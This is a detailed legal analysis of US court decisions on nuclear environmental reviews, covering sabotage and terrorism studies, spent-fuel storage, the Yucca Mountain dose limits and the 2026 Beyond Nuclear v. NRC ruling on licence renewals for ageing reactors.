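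In August 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of design changes for Limerick, and its staff reported no significant new information bearing on the licence. NRC staff later acknowledged in a paper that the court had "effectively required" this work, and described similar reviews for later plants. The practice grew into the analysis of severe-accident mitigation alternatives, in which engineers list possible changes, estimate how much each would reduce the probability-weighted consequences of an accident, and compare the benefit with the cost. The NRC's licence-renewal rules came to require this analysis for plants that had not yet had one.

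That comparison requires a probability, and the NRC maintained that nobody could estimate one for sabotage. Limerick Ecology Action had asked the NRC to study sabotage too. Becker upheld the NRC's refusal because the group had not produced enough evidence to support its claim. Judge Anthony Scirica dissented because he found no law that let the NRC ignore a risk because it could not quantify it.

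### Two courts on terrorist attacks

The same argument came up again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That December PG&E asked to store spent fuel at Diablo Canyon in steel canisters inside up to 140 concrete casks. The Mothers for Peace wanted the NRC to study what an attack on the casks would do. The NRC answered that an attack was too far removed from the natural consequences of a licence, that nobody could determine its probability, that NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis, and that security secrets should not be discussed in a public process.

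On 2 June 2006 a Ninth Circuit panel unanimously rejected all four reasons. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Sidney Thomas (2006) observed that the group had asked about a range of likely effects, not the worst imaginable one. On 31 March 2009 a Third Circuit panel, also unanimous, let the NRC renew the licence of the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey without a separate study of an aircraft attack. Judge Jane Roth (2009) openly disagreed with the Ninth Circuit in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

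| Point in dispute | Thomas (Ninth Circuit) | Roth (Third Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Is an attack "remote and highly speculative"? | Does the licence have a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the harm? |
| Result | The NRC cannot call attacks remote while it reviews its security "top to bottom" against them | The link is too weak, because an attack needs a criminal and a failure by the agencies that guard the airspace |
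| No reliable probability | The NRC can still study methods of attack, weak points and possible releases | A bare claim that a risk is unquantifiable is no excuse, but the challenger must show that a better analysis is possible |
| Secrecy | The NRC may withhold details but must do the study | Secrecy is a reason to handle the matter outside NEPA |
| Earlier study | None that met NEPA | A generic study of 1996 had already covered sabotage |

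Roth took her test from *Metropolitan Edison*. Thomas thought that case irrelevant, because it concerned illness from fear and the Supreme Court had expressly set aside the effects of an actual accident. His reading seems better. Roth also relied on *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), where the Supreme Court excused a truck-safety agency from studying traffic it had no power to keep out. She reasoned that the NRC does not control the airspace. But the NRC requires reactors to withstand earthquakes, which it does not control either, and New Jersey wanted it to consider changes at the plant, which it does regulate.

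Thomas's argument from the security review is weaker than it looks. An agency may sensibly guard against an event it considers very unlikely if the result would be terrible. Roth cited an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that taking precautions does not by itself create a duty under NEPA. If it did, agencies would increase their legal risk by taking precautions.

The NRC had a reasonable case against putting a number on the risk of terrorism. Terrorists choose their targets, so past frequencies are a poor guide, and an invented probability could mislead people. But an agency that declines to estimate a risk and then leaves it out reaches the same decision as if it had estimated the risk at zero, without having to defend that estimate. Thomas noted that in 1983 the NRC had itself recommended expert judgment, in numbers or in words, for hazards with little data, and had listed sabotage alongside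 earthquakes.

Roth's alternative ground, that the NRC had already assessed the risk, is more persuasive. In the 1996 study the NRC had called the risk from sabotage small and expected the damage to be no worse than from a severe accident with an internal cause. That comparison limits the expected damage from an attack but not how often attacks occur. If a severe accident has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year and an equally harmful attack has the same chance, the total risk doubles. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the total is eleven times as high, and a filter or stronger wall that was too expensive before might be worth buying. Roth left it to New Jersey to show that the NRC could do better, which is hard for an outsider when the details of a plant's defences are secret.

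In 2007 the Supreme Court declined to review the Ninth Circuit's decision. The NRC then wrote a supplementary assessment of an attack on the Diablo Canyon casks. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2011), the Ninth Circuit rejected the group's challenge to that assessment and its request for a closed hearing on the secret material. The Navy also had to consider terrorism when it planned to redevelop a site in downtown San Diego. It did so, and the Ninth Circuit upheld its review in *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016).

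## Two waste rules that courts struck down: spent-fuel storage and Yucca Mountain

PG&E wanted casks at Diablo Canyon because its spent fuel had nowhere else to go. Engineers had given the early reactors only small storage pools because they expected the fuel, once cooled, to go to a reprocessing plant or a repository. But President Carter suspended commercial reprocessing in 1977, out of concern that plutonium would spread, and the government had not built a repository. The NRC later predicted that the fuel could stay safely at the reactors until a repository opened, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited how much radiation people might receive from a repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. The D.C. Circuit ruled against both agencies, for different reasons.

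### The NRC has to justify its confidence

In November 1976 the owners of Vermont Yankee and of the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota asked the NRC to let them pack spent fuel more tightly. Vermont Yankee's pool held 600 fuel assemblies, and without more room the reactor would have had to shut down in August 1978. New racks would fit 2,000 assemblies into the same pool, enough to last until 1987. The NRC's staff checked that the racks were safe but did not consider what would happen if the fuel was still there when the plants' licences ran out, between 2007 and 2009.

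The NRC's appeal board thought the commissioners had already addressed whether nuclear waste could be disposed of safely. The commissioners had expressed "reasonable confidence" in safe disposal in 1977, when they denied an NRDC petition to stop licensing reactors. Commissioner Bradford objected that no evidentiary hearing had tested that confidence.

In *Minnesota v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), the D.C. Circuit sent the matter back to the NRC. The agency had to decide whether there was reasonable assurance that an off-site facility would be available for the fuel by 2007–2009 and, if not, whether the fuel could stay safely at the plants after that. Judge Leventhal's opinion let the NRC answer these questions once for all plants and, following *Vermont Yankee*, did not tell it how to run the proceeding. He accepted that the answer "can never rise above a prediction". Judge Tamm,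 who agreed, added that storage at the plants might be for an indefinite period.

Leventhal left the new racks in place because cancelling the permission would effectively have shut the reactors. In November 1979 the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused NRDC's request to halt licensing while the agency worked on its answer. In 1982 the court let another pool expansion stand, in *Potomac Alliance v. NRC*, but warned that it might stop allowing expansions if the NRC had not finished by 30 June 1983. The NRC published its Waste Confidence Decision fourteen months after that date. It found that burial was technically feasible and that fuel would be safe in the meantime. It later revised its forecasts twice.

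| Year of decision | When the NRC expected a repository | How long fuel could safely stay at a plant after its licence ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |

The Department of Energy withdrew its application to build the Yucca Mountain repository in 2010, the year the NRC stopped giving a date.

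### New York v. NRC (2012)

Four states, several environmental groups and the Prairie Island Indian Community, whose homeland is near the Minnesota plant, challenged the 2010 update. In June 2012 a unanimous panel struck it down in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

The NRC argued that NEPA did not require a full study because the update did not license anything. Chief Judge David Sentelle answered that licensing boards would have to accept the update's findings in every later case, so it was in effect one stage of each licence. NEPA therefore required either an EIS or a shorter environmental assessment that justified a finding of no significant impact. The NRC said it had written such an assessment, but Sentelle found three gaps in it.

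The NRC had not considered what would happen if no repository ever opened. Sentelle wrote that it apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository". He shared the challengers' doubts about whether politicians would ever agree on a site, but he did not need to decide whether the NRC's optimism was reasonable. Even "reasonable assurance" of success leaves some chance of failure, and the NRC had not claimed that the chance was negligible. The agency replied that Table S-3 already covered the effects of waste. But the table is based on the assumption that a repository exists, so it could not show the effects of not having one. The NRC also called the extra study an "abstract exercise", a phrase from *Baltimore Gas*. Sentelle thought it was quite concrete, since without a repository the fuel would stay at the plants permanently.

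The NRC had also relied too heavily on the past when it considered leaks. Several pools had leaked radioactive water into the ground, and the agency reasoned that because these leaks had done negligible short-term harm to health, later ones would too. Sentelle objected that the earlier leaks might have been harmless because of conditions at those particular sites, or through "sheer luck". A small number of cases can't rule out luck. If one leak in four were harmful, ten leaks in a row would still all be harmless about 6 per cent of the time. The NRC also wanted to double the period of storage after a licence ended, so its prediction covered nearly a century at some plants. It had not studied how pools would behave in the additional years.

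The agency pointed to its inspections and to 26 improvements that a task force had recommended. Nobody had yet tested the improvements, and Sentelle took the argument about inspections to mean that pools would not leak because the NRC was "on duty". Merely citing a compliance programme, he wrote, "is in no way sufficient to support a scientific finding" that the pools would cause no significant harm. (The D.C. Circuit later distinguished this ruling in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), where the NRC had cited its oversight to support an analysis and not to replace one.)

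The NRC had done more work on fires, which can start if a pool loses its water, exposing the fuel to air. It had found a fire extremely unlikely, even under what it considered the worst combination of conditions, but had not examined how much harm one would do. The states' brief, *State of New York v. NRC*, noted that the agency did not deny that a fire would be catastrophic. Sentelle held that an agency must "put the weights on both sides of the scale" by considering the harm as well as its probability, unless that probability is effectively zero.

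Suppose, for example, that each pool has a one-in-a-million chance of a fire in any year. The chance of at least one fire among 100 pools over 60 years is then about 0.6 per cent. The expected number of deaths is 0.6 if a fire would kill 100 people, and 60 if it would kill 10,000. An agency that has estimated only the probability of a fire can't tell which of these risks it is accepting.

Sentelle acknowledged that the NRC's technical judgments called for the "most deferential" treatment under *Baltimore Gas*, but thought the agency had not done enough analysis to earn it. The two decisions are consistent because in *Baltimore Gas* the NRC had at least studied how buried waste might escape, whereas in 2010 it had not studied the effects of failing to build a repository.

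The ruling was also narrower than the challengers wanted. They had asked for a separate study of every plant, but Sentelle allowed a general one. He also rejected their argument that any fire risk that was more than remote and speculative required a full EIS. The NRC could multiply probability by consequence, conclude that the result was insignificant and expect a court to defer.

### The halt and the 2014 study

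Because Sentelle had vacated the rule, the NRC could not carry on as it had in 1979. It stopped all licensing that relied on the rule and set up a directorate to write a new one, according to the NRC's *Waste Confidence* page. The halt applied only to final decisions, so staff kept reviewing applications. The halt did not close any running reactor, because under the APA a licence stays in force while the agency considers a timely request to renew it. The NRC resumed issuing licences after it adopted a new rule in 2014, a little over two years after the judgment.

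This time the NRC wrote a full generic EIS, which ran to nearly 1,300 pages in the copy filed in court. The agency considered the possibility that the fuel would remain at the surface indefinitely. It assumed that plant owners would empty their pools within 60 years of the end of a licence, and that someone would then replace the dry casks every 100 years. It studied how leaks might start and spread, including leaks that went unnoticed for a long time. It estimated the consequences of a fire using data from a plant at Surry, Virginia, and another near Lake Michigan.

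The states and NRDC sued again, and in *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016) another unanimous panel upheld the new rule, with Sentelle again writing the opinion. He admitted that the study was imperfect. Its earthquake data covered about 70 per cent of reactor sites, and the NRC conceded that a fire might do more harm at the most densely populated sites than at the two it had used in its analysis. The agency had also discussed the chance that a repository would never open without putting a number on it, which Sentelle accepted because NRDC had not shown how anyone could do better. The analysis had to be "thorough and comprehensive" but did not have to cover the worst case. An opponent with evidence that a particular plant was different could ask the NRC to waive the rule, and the NRC conceded that courts could review a refusal.

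The weakest part of the study was its assumption that people would look after the casks for ever. The NRC admitted that the effects would be "catastrophic" if they stopped, but judged this "remote", partly because the sites are highly visible and a government would be unlikely to abandon them. Sentelle found the assumption reasonable, and necessary for estimating the other effects. Yet in 2012 he had rejected the argument that the NRC's oversight would keep pools safe for a century, and now he accepted that someone would oversee the casks permanently. He could fairly say that the rest of the NRC's study contained real analysis. But the safety of indefinite storage depends almost entirely on people continuing to look after the casks. If the chance that they abandon them is 1 in 10,000 each year, the chance that they do so within 10,000 years is 63 per cent.

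The rule changed little in practice. Boards again had to accept the NRC's general findings, licensing resumed, and the rule placed no new requirements on pools or casks. But the NRC's case for licensing no longer depended on a repository opening in time.

### Yucca Mountain and the 10,000-year limit

In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to stop studying other sites and concentrate on Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic rock about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. The department planned to put up to 70,000 metric tons of waste in tunnels 1,000 feet below the surface and 1,000 feet above the water table. Metal containers would keep water away from the waste at first, but the planners expected them to leak or fail eventually, perhaps after thousands of years. They relied on the rock to slow and dilute whatever escaped, and had to ask how much radiation would reach people and when.

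In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress required the EPA's standard for the site to be "based upon and consistent with" what the National Academy of Sciences found and advised. The Academy's committee on Yucca Mountain reported in 1995 that there was "no scientific basis" for ending the compliance period at 10,000 years. It found that the site's geology was stable enough to support predictions for about a million years, and that the highest doses might not occur until several hundred thousand years had passed, long after a 10,000-year limit would expire. The committee recommended applying the standard at the time of greatest risk, as long as the geology remained stable. It did not recommend a particular dose, and it noted that the choice of period also had "policy aspects" that it had not addressed.

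In 2001 the EPA chose 10,000 years anyway. Its rule capped the dose at 15 millirem a year for a hypothetical person who lived about 11 miles south of the waste and ate and drank as local people did. The average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The Department of Energy also had to calculate and publish the highest dose after 10,000 years, but no limit applied to that dose, so the department could meet the standard even if it predicted a very large one.

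The EPA chose 10,000 years partly because it thought that computer models could produce figures for much later times, but not figures reliable enough to decide a licence. Several other countries used 10,000 years, and so did the EPA's own rules for other long-lived hazardous waste. The EPA also thought a shorter period would focus attention on the design of the repository, which engineers can control.

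Nevada, NRDC and other groups sued. The court had to decide whether anyone could claim to be injured by a leak that might take thousands of years to reach them. It accepted that Ed Goedhart could. He was a member of two of the groups and lived 18 miles from the mountain, in a community that used the local groundwater.

The court vacated the 10,000-year limit in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). Judge David Tatel, who wrote this part of the opinion and also joined Sentelle's in 2012, agreed that "based upon and consistent with" was flexible language. He applied *Chevron*, under which the EPA needed only a reasonable reading of that language. The agency pointed out that Congress had not wanted the Academy to set the standard itself, and a congressional report supported this. But the EPA had adopted the limit that the Academy had examined and rejected.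 Tatel wrote that the agency's reading would make sense only in a world where "based upon" meant "in disregard of". He thought that neither the Academy's brief remark about policy nor the requirement to publish a peak dose that no limit governed made the reading reasonable.

Tatel added that the case might have been very different if the EPA had started from the peak dose and then adjusted for policy. As it was, the agency could write a new standard or ask Congress for permission to depart from the Academy's advice. The Las Vegas Sun's *Yucca standard won't be appealed* quoted Nevada's lawyer, Joseph Egan, who doubted that many senators would vote to override both the Academy and the court.

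### The million-year standard

The EPA issued its replacement four years later, in *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008).

| Time after disposal | 2001 rule | 2005 proposal | 2008 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 years | 15 millirem a year | 15 millirem a year | 15 millirem a year |
| 10,000 to 1 million years | No limit | 350 millirem a year | 100 millirem a year |

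The EPA based its proposed limit of 350 millirem a year on the difference in natural radiation between Amargosa Valley, the town near the site, and Colorado. Most people who commented on the figure thought it far too high. The final limit of 100 millirem is the one international bodies recommend for the public's exposure to radiation from sources other than nature and medicine.

A change in the statistics may have mattered as much. The Department of Energy would run its model many times with different assumptions. For the later period, the EPA had proposed to compare the median result with the limit. The final rule uses the mean, so a small chance of a very bad outcome counts against the repository. Suppose 90 runs out of 100 predict a dose of 10 millirem and the other ten predict 2,000. The median is 10, which would pass easily. The mean is 209, which is below the proposed limit but more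 than twice the final one.

It is still open to question whether a limit that rises nearly sevenfold after 10,000 years follows the Academy's advice. Robert Fri, who had chaired the Academy's committee, told a Senate hearing in 2006 that a higher limit after 10,000 years did not conflict with what the committee intended. He was speaking for himself and took no position on the number. He thought the standard could become too strict if the EPA applied the 15-millirem limit for a million years to a person it had already defined cautiously.

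### An analysis nobody did and advice the EPA rejected

The NRC lost in 2012 because it had left out work that it could do later without giving up its conclusion. The EPA, by contrast, had done a good deal of analysis and explained at length why it disagreed with the Academy's report. That might have satisfied the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test, which Tatel never reached, but Congress had required the standard to follow the Academy's scientific advice. Some people later urged the EPA to keep the 10,000-year limit and defend it better, arguing that the court had objected only to the presentation. The EPA replied, probably correctly, that it was not clear how its policy concerns could be reconciled with the Academy's advice.

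By naming the adviser, Congress also made the judges' task easier. Tatel did not have to know how water moves through volcanic rock to see that the EPA's rule conflicted with the Academy's report. Bazelon had feared that a judge's private scientific adviser would in effect decide the case, but Congress had chosen this adviser in advance and anyone could read its advice. Tatel deferred to the EPA where its rule did not conflict with the report. When Nevada argued that people might settle and farm much closer to the repository than the EPA assumed, he upheld the EPA because it had evidence that pumping irrigation water from more than 300 feet down would cost more than the water was worth.

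After *Loper Bright*, judges would interpret "based upon and consistent with" for themselves, so an agency in the EPA's position would probably still lose today.

The EPA and the NRC also made different assumptions about the future. The Academy found no scientific basis for predicting human activity beyond a few hundred years at most, and the EPA expected warning signs and guards around Yucca Mountain to fail eventually. The NRC assumed in 2014 that people would guard and replace casks forever. Visible casks may be harder to forget than buried waste, but that hardly explains the whole difference.

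### Did the rulings only cost time?

A common complaint about rulings like these is that the agency spends years writing a longer document and then reaches the same decision. The 2012 case comes close to this. For about two years, the NRC issued no final licences that depended on the rule, and the new rule did not require any owner to change how it stored fuel. The public did gain information, because the NRC now had to describe what storage without a repository would involve and state that abandoning the fuel would be catastrophic. NEPA requires no more than that, but a person living beside a crowded pool might reasonably have hoped for a change in how the fuel was stored.

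The complaint fits the Yucca Mountain case less well. The ruling led the EPA to set a binding limit for 990,000 years that previously had none, and the agency made that limit stricter in response to public comment. It is also hard to blame the court for much delay. The Department of Energy applied for its licence in June 2008, four months before the EPA finished the new standard, and withdrew the application two years later after a change of president. However, the repository has not been built, so the stricter limit has not yet protected anybody.

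Courts can limit the disruption by sending a decision back without vacating it, as Leventhal did in 1979. No reactor had to stop, but the NRC took more than five years to produce its findings and missed the court's deadline. After Sentelle vacated the rule in 2012, the agency completed a much larger study in less than half that time. It had a head start because it was already working on an EIS for storage beyond 60 years, but the halt in licensing also gave the NRC and the companies waiting for licences a strong reason to want the study finished, which the 1979 ruling had not.

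## Beyond Nuclear v. NRC (2026): ageing reactors, climate change and margins of error

Ten years after it upheld the NRC's study of fuel storage, the D.C. Circuit reviewed another of the agency's generic statements, this one about accidents at reactors that may run for 80 years. In the meantime, in a case about a railway, the Supreme Court had told federal judges, and the D.C. Circuit in particular, to interfere less with studies written under NEPA.

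### Seven County and the "broad zone of reasonableness"

A coalition of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator, approved it after preparing an EIS of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit held that the Board should also have examined the drilling the railway would encourage and the refining at the other end. On 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court reversed 8–0. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Court held that the Board did not have to study projects separate from the railway in time and place, and that the lower court had failed to give it the "substantial deference" NEPA requires.

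Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices, told courts not to "micromanage" an agency's choices about the scope and detail of an EIS if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". He applied the phrase "most deferential" from *Baltimore Gas* to an agency's predictive and scientific judgments generally, including its view of what counts as significant. Justice O'Connor had used it for predictions at the frontiers of science, a category that hardly includes forecasts of rail traffic.

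Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result. She would have relied on *Public Citizen*, the truck-safety case, because the Board had no power to refuse a railway over what other people did with the oil it carried, so studying those effects could not have changed its decision. Kavanaugh's reasoning helps any agency that has written an EIS, but Sotomayor's would be of little use to the NRC in a case about reactor accidents, because the NRC can refuse or restrict a licence on account of them.

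Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. The law firm Hogan Lovells thought the decision had "fundamentally altered" judicial review of impact statements. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* welcomed it as the end of an era, but noted that the Supreme Court had never ruled for a challenger under NEPA. An agency's mistake may also have less serious consequences than before. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains that a court that finds a study inadequate need not cancel the approval while the agency does more work.

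### What the NRC called "small"

A reactor's first licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC may renew it for 20 years at a time. By the end of 2024, the agency had renewed the licences of 85 of the 94 reactors then operating in the United States. Some owners wanted a second renewal, to 80 years, but in 2022 the commissioners ruled that the agency's generic environmental impact statements of 1996 and 2013 covered only first renewals. The NRC's staff therefore wrote a new version, which the agency adopted in August 2024.

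The new GEIS covers 80 environmental issues. The NRC settled 59 of them for all plants, so a licensing board must normally accept its findings on those. One of the 59 is the effect of severe accidents. The NRC called this effect "small" because it judged meltdowns so unlikely that their probability-weighted consequences were low, not because a meltdown would do little harm.

Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power, and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike the rule down. They complained that the NRC had ignored how worn-out parts and a changing climate could make accidents more likely. The industry's trade association and two plant owners joined the case on the NRC's side. In the *Initial Brief of Intervenor-Respondents*, their lawyers Ginsberg, Rund and colleagues (2025) said that the generic findings would save the agency and industry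 more than $100 million, and that the challengers were trying to reopen safety questions under another name.

The court ruled for the NRC on 21 July 2026 in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Judge Bradley Garcia wrote the opinion for a unanimous panel.

### A margin of 120, on average

Garcia relied heavily on the NRC's margin of error. In 1996 the agency had calculated an upper bound on the accident risk at each plant. It used population and wind patterns to extend the results of detailed studies of 28 plants to 74. Owners later estimated the risk themselves when they applied to renew their licences. On average, the 1996 bounds were about 120 times higher than the owners' estimates.

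The NRC described a 120-fold reduction in estimated risk as a "decrease of more than 10,000 percent", and the D.C. Circuit repeated the figure. A risk cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, and this reduction is about 99 per cent. A figure above 10,000 per cent would be correct only for an increase, since the estimate would have to rise by 11,900 per cent to get back to a bound 120 times as high.

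The average also covers a wide range. Appendix E of the NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* (2024) gives both figures for 101 reactors, some of which have since closed. The figures are in person-rem, the sum of the doses to everyone exposed, so 1 rem to each of 1,000 people is 1,000 person-rem. Each figure is already weighted by the probability of an accident.

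| Plant | 1996 upper bound (person-rem per reactor-year) | Later estimate (person-rem per reactor-year) | Bound ÷ estimate, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diablo Canyon 1 and 2 | 346 | 101 | 3 |
| Three Mile Island 1 | 4,381 | 593 | 7 |
| Indian Point 2 | 9,727 | 332 | 29 |
| Peach Bottom 2 and 3 | 2,950 | 15 | 201 |
| Susquehanna 1 and 2 | 4,010 | 4 | 1,055 |

The last column averages 120 across all 101 reactors, but a few very large ratios pull the average up. Half the reactors have a ratio of 39 or less, and 26 have one below 20. The ratio of the summed bounds to the summed estimates is about 32, which is a better guide to the total risk. The comparison also sets cautious upper bounds against estimates that are not upper bounds, so part of the gap would exist even if nobody had learned anything new about reactors.

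The NRC expected some other factors to raise the risk four- or five-fold, but Garcia thought the 120-fold overstatement "dramatically" outweighed this. These factors multiply the risk, so if the plants' estimates include none of this increase, a five-fold rise would cut a margin of 120 to 24 and a margin of 32 to about 6. At Diablo Canyon, even a four-fold rise would take the estimate to 404, above the plant's own bound of 346.

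That would not necessarily make the risk at Diablo Canyon significant. The plant's bound was already low, and in 1996 the NRC had called the risk small at every plant because reactors add only a small fraction to the risks people already face. That included Indian Point, where the bound was 9,727 person-rem and 7.7 delayed deaths per reactor-year. Three Mile Island has the highest later estimate in the table, and five times that figure is still less than a third of Indian Point's bound. So the NRC's conclusion probably holds, though with a much smaller margin than "10,000 percent" suggests. The challengers did not make this argument. Garcia noted that they had not questioned the claim that the risk would have to grow more than 100-fold to matter.

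### Ageing parts and constant failure rates

To estimate how often accidents will happen, engineers need to know how often pumps, valves and other parts will fail. The NRC assumed that failure rates stay constant, so a part is as likely to fail in a reactor's seventieth year as in its thirtieth. The agency's reason was that owners must inspect, maintain and replace equipment, and that its rules are designed to keep failure rates near constant.

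If wear raises a part's chance of failing by 5 per cent a year, that chance is seven times as high after 40 years. An accident that requires two such parts to fail independently becomes about 50 times as likely, and one that requires three becomes about 350 times as likely. Reactors are maintained, and replacing a worn part resets its failure rate. But the assumption that ageing does not raise the risk depends on the quality of the maintenance, and some parts are much harder to replace than a valve.

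*Petitioners' Final Opening Brief* (Curran and Leary, 2025) recounts that in 2014 the NRC's own staff told the commissioners that the hardest problems after 60 years of operation would be brittle reactor vessels, cracking inside the reactor, decaying concrete and old electrical cables. The staff recommended new safety rules for second licence renewals, but the commissioners declined to adopt them. A five-volume study by the NRC and the Department of Energy then found "gaps in knowledge" about these problems, including little or no data on vessels with more than 60 years' worth of radiation exposure. The NRC's 2017 guidance was not binding and left the industry to resolve the open questions.

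The NRC also had little experience to learn from. Curran and Leary (2025), in *Petitioners' Initial Reply Brief*, pointed out that it had approved only four applications for second renewals, and that none of those extra terms would begin before 2032. They would have accepted a discussion in words instead of a calculation, if the NRC had seriously considered what might happen.

The challengers relied on the 2012 ruling about spent-fuel pools, in which the court had refused to accept the NRC's inspections as proof that pools would not leak. Garcia answered that the NRC had not studied future leaks in that case. For the 2024 statement, it had studied severe accidents at length and modelled the failure of parts. It cited its maintenance rules only to explain why it had not assumed that failure rates would rise. The court had allowed that kind of support in 2016.

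This is a fair reading of the two cases, but it depends on how broadly one defines the subject of the study. The NRC had studied accidents, but on the narrower question of whether old parts will fail more often, it relied mainly on its own oversight, much as it had in 2012. Garcia also replied that the staff's concerns had led to years of research and revised guidance, so the agency had not simply forgotten them, and that the challengers had offered "no concrete basis" for thinking that the maintenance programmes would fail.

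They also accused the NRC of changing its explanation in court. In the statement, the agency had called ageing and climate change "outside the scope" of its environmental review, but its lawyers told the court that it had considered both. Only the reasons an agency gave at the time should count. Garcia rejected the accusation on climate change because the NRC had also written, in its answers to public comments, that its large margins could absorb "imperfectly quantified factors". That passage is weak support for the conclusion, but the agency did write it before anyone sued.

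### Judge Millett's question

The NRC concentrated on earthquakes and fires among natural hazards, because plant studies showed that these usually add most to the risk. High winds, floods and tornadoes "generally, but not always" add much less. The challengers replied that such studies describe past weather. The NRC requires a plant to withstand the worst natural events recorded in its area, with some allowance for gaps in the record. The challengers' expert, Jeffrey Mitman, gave examples of hazards the record might miss. The Oconee reactors in South Carolina lie downstream of two large dams, and Turkey Point stands on low ground on the Florida coast. At Duane Arnold in Iowa, a windstorm cut off outside power, and debris then collected at the intakes for the water that cools the emergency generators.

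At the hearing on 30 October 2025, Judge Patricia Millett asked how an assessment could be reasonable if it measured past risk and not "the risk to come", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear License Renewal Case Hinges on Scope of Future Risk* (2025). In 2012, the court faulted the NRC's reasoning about pool leaks on much the same ground.

Millett nevertheless joined Garcia's opinion. Garcia reasoned that the NRC did not need to forecast future weather if no plausible forecast would change the result. Storms contributed little to the risk on current data, the margin was large, and the agency could act later if conditions changed. Nobody had supplied an estimate, "or even speculation", that worse storms could meaningfully reduce the margin.

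For a typical plant, the arithmetic supports him. If storms and floods cause 2 per cent of the accident risk, they would have to become more than 1,000 times as dangerous to raise the total risk 24-fold. The arithmetic supports him less where the NRC's "not always" applies. At a plant where floods cause half the risk and the margin is 10, a 19-fold increase in the danger from floods would use up the margin. A rise that large may still be unlikely, but an engineer could study the question at a particular site.

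The NRC had accepted that reasoning for the effects of climate change on water, air and wildlife. It decided that these varied too much from place to place for a generic answer, and left them to the study for each plant. Yet it settled the effect on accidents for all plants at once. This may have been the challengers' best argument, but the court never considered it because they had raised it only in their reply brief.

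Garcia also put the burden of producing an estimate on the challengers, although the NRC had the models and the staff. This is defensible under *Seven County*, since an agency may decide that further study is not worth the effort. But it makes a generic finding hard to overturn when the information that might disprove it does not exist yet. The decision allowed the NRC to treat climate impacts as too small to change its conclusion without estimating them. Beyond Nuclear (2026) complained, less precisely, that it allowed the agency "to ignore climate impacts".

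### Routes left open for a single plant

The court stressed that people who live near an unusual plant still have options. They can ask the NRC to waive a generic finding by filing a sworn statement that describes the "special circumstances" in detail. In some cases they can join the hearing on that plant's renewal and present evidence about it. The owner must disclose any significant new information it knows of, and the NRC must evaluate it. The agency also reviews the whole generic environmental impact statement every ten years. Only owners who have never done the design-change study that grew out of *Limerick* must still do one.

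Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club tried one of these routes while the main case was pending. Their *Hearing Request, Petition to Intervene, and Request to Hold Proceeding in Abeyance* (2025) sought a hearing on the environmental study for a second licence renewal at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania. The published figures do not help them much, because Peach Bottom's margin is 201. A challenger would have a stronger argument at a plant with a margin closer to 10, particularly if it also has an unusual flood risk.

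### Who may sue

A federal court can hear a case only if the person bringing it has standing, which means an actual or threatened injury that the court could remedy. Nobody disputed standing in *Beyond Nuclear*, but judges must check it anyway. The groups had members who lived within ten miles of reactors. Garcia held that exposure to the risk of a severe accident was a sufficient injury, citing the Yucca Mountain case. This contrasts oddly with *Metropolitan Edison*, under which the agency need not study how living with the risk of an accident affects a person's health, even though that risk gives the person the right to sue under NEPA.

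A person with standing still cannot challenge an agency's decision in court if the law requires them to have been a party before the agency and they were not. The Supreme Court enforced that requirement on 18 June 2025 in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*. The NRC had licensed a private company to store spent fuel in Andrews County, in west Texas. Texas had commented on the draft environmental impact statement. Fasken Land and Minerals, which had oil interests nearby, had asked to join the licensing hearing, but the NRC refused. A federal appeals court cancelled the licence at their request. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three, because neither had been a party to the licensing proceeding.

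Kavanaugh wrote that opinion too. He held that the only parties to a licensing case are the applicant and those the NRC has allowed to intervene, so sending comments does not make anyone a party. Fasken could ask a court to review the NRC's refusal to let it intervene, but it had already tried that and lost. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, thought both challengers had participated enough to count as parties. The majority did not decide whether the NRC had the power to license the site.

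The decision matters less for general rules, because appeals courts usually treat people who comment on a proposed rule as parties to the rulemaking, and Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club had commented on the 2024 rule. To challenge a single licence, however, a neighbour must first persuade the NRC to admit an objection, or persuade a court that the NRC was wrong to refuse. The plant-specific routes that Garcia described therefore begin with the agency whose decision the neighbour wants to challenge.

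### The 2026 proposal to narrow environmental reviews

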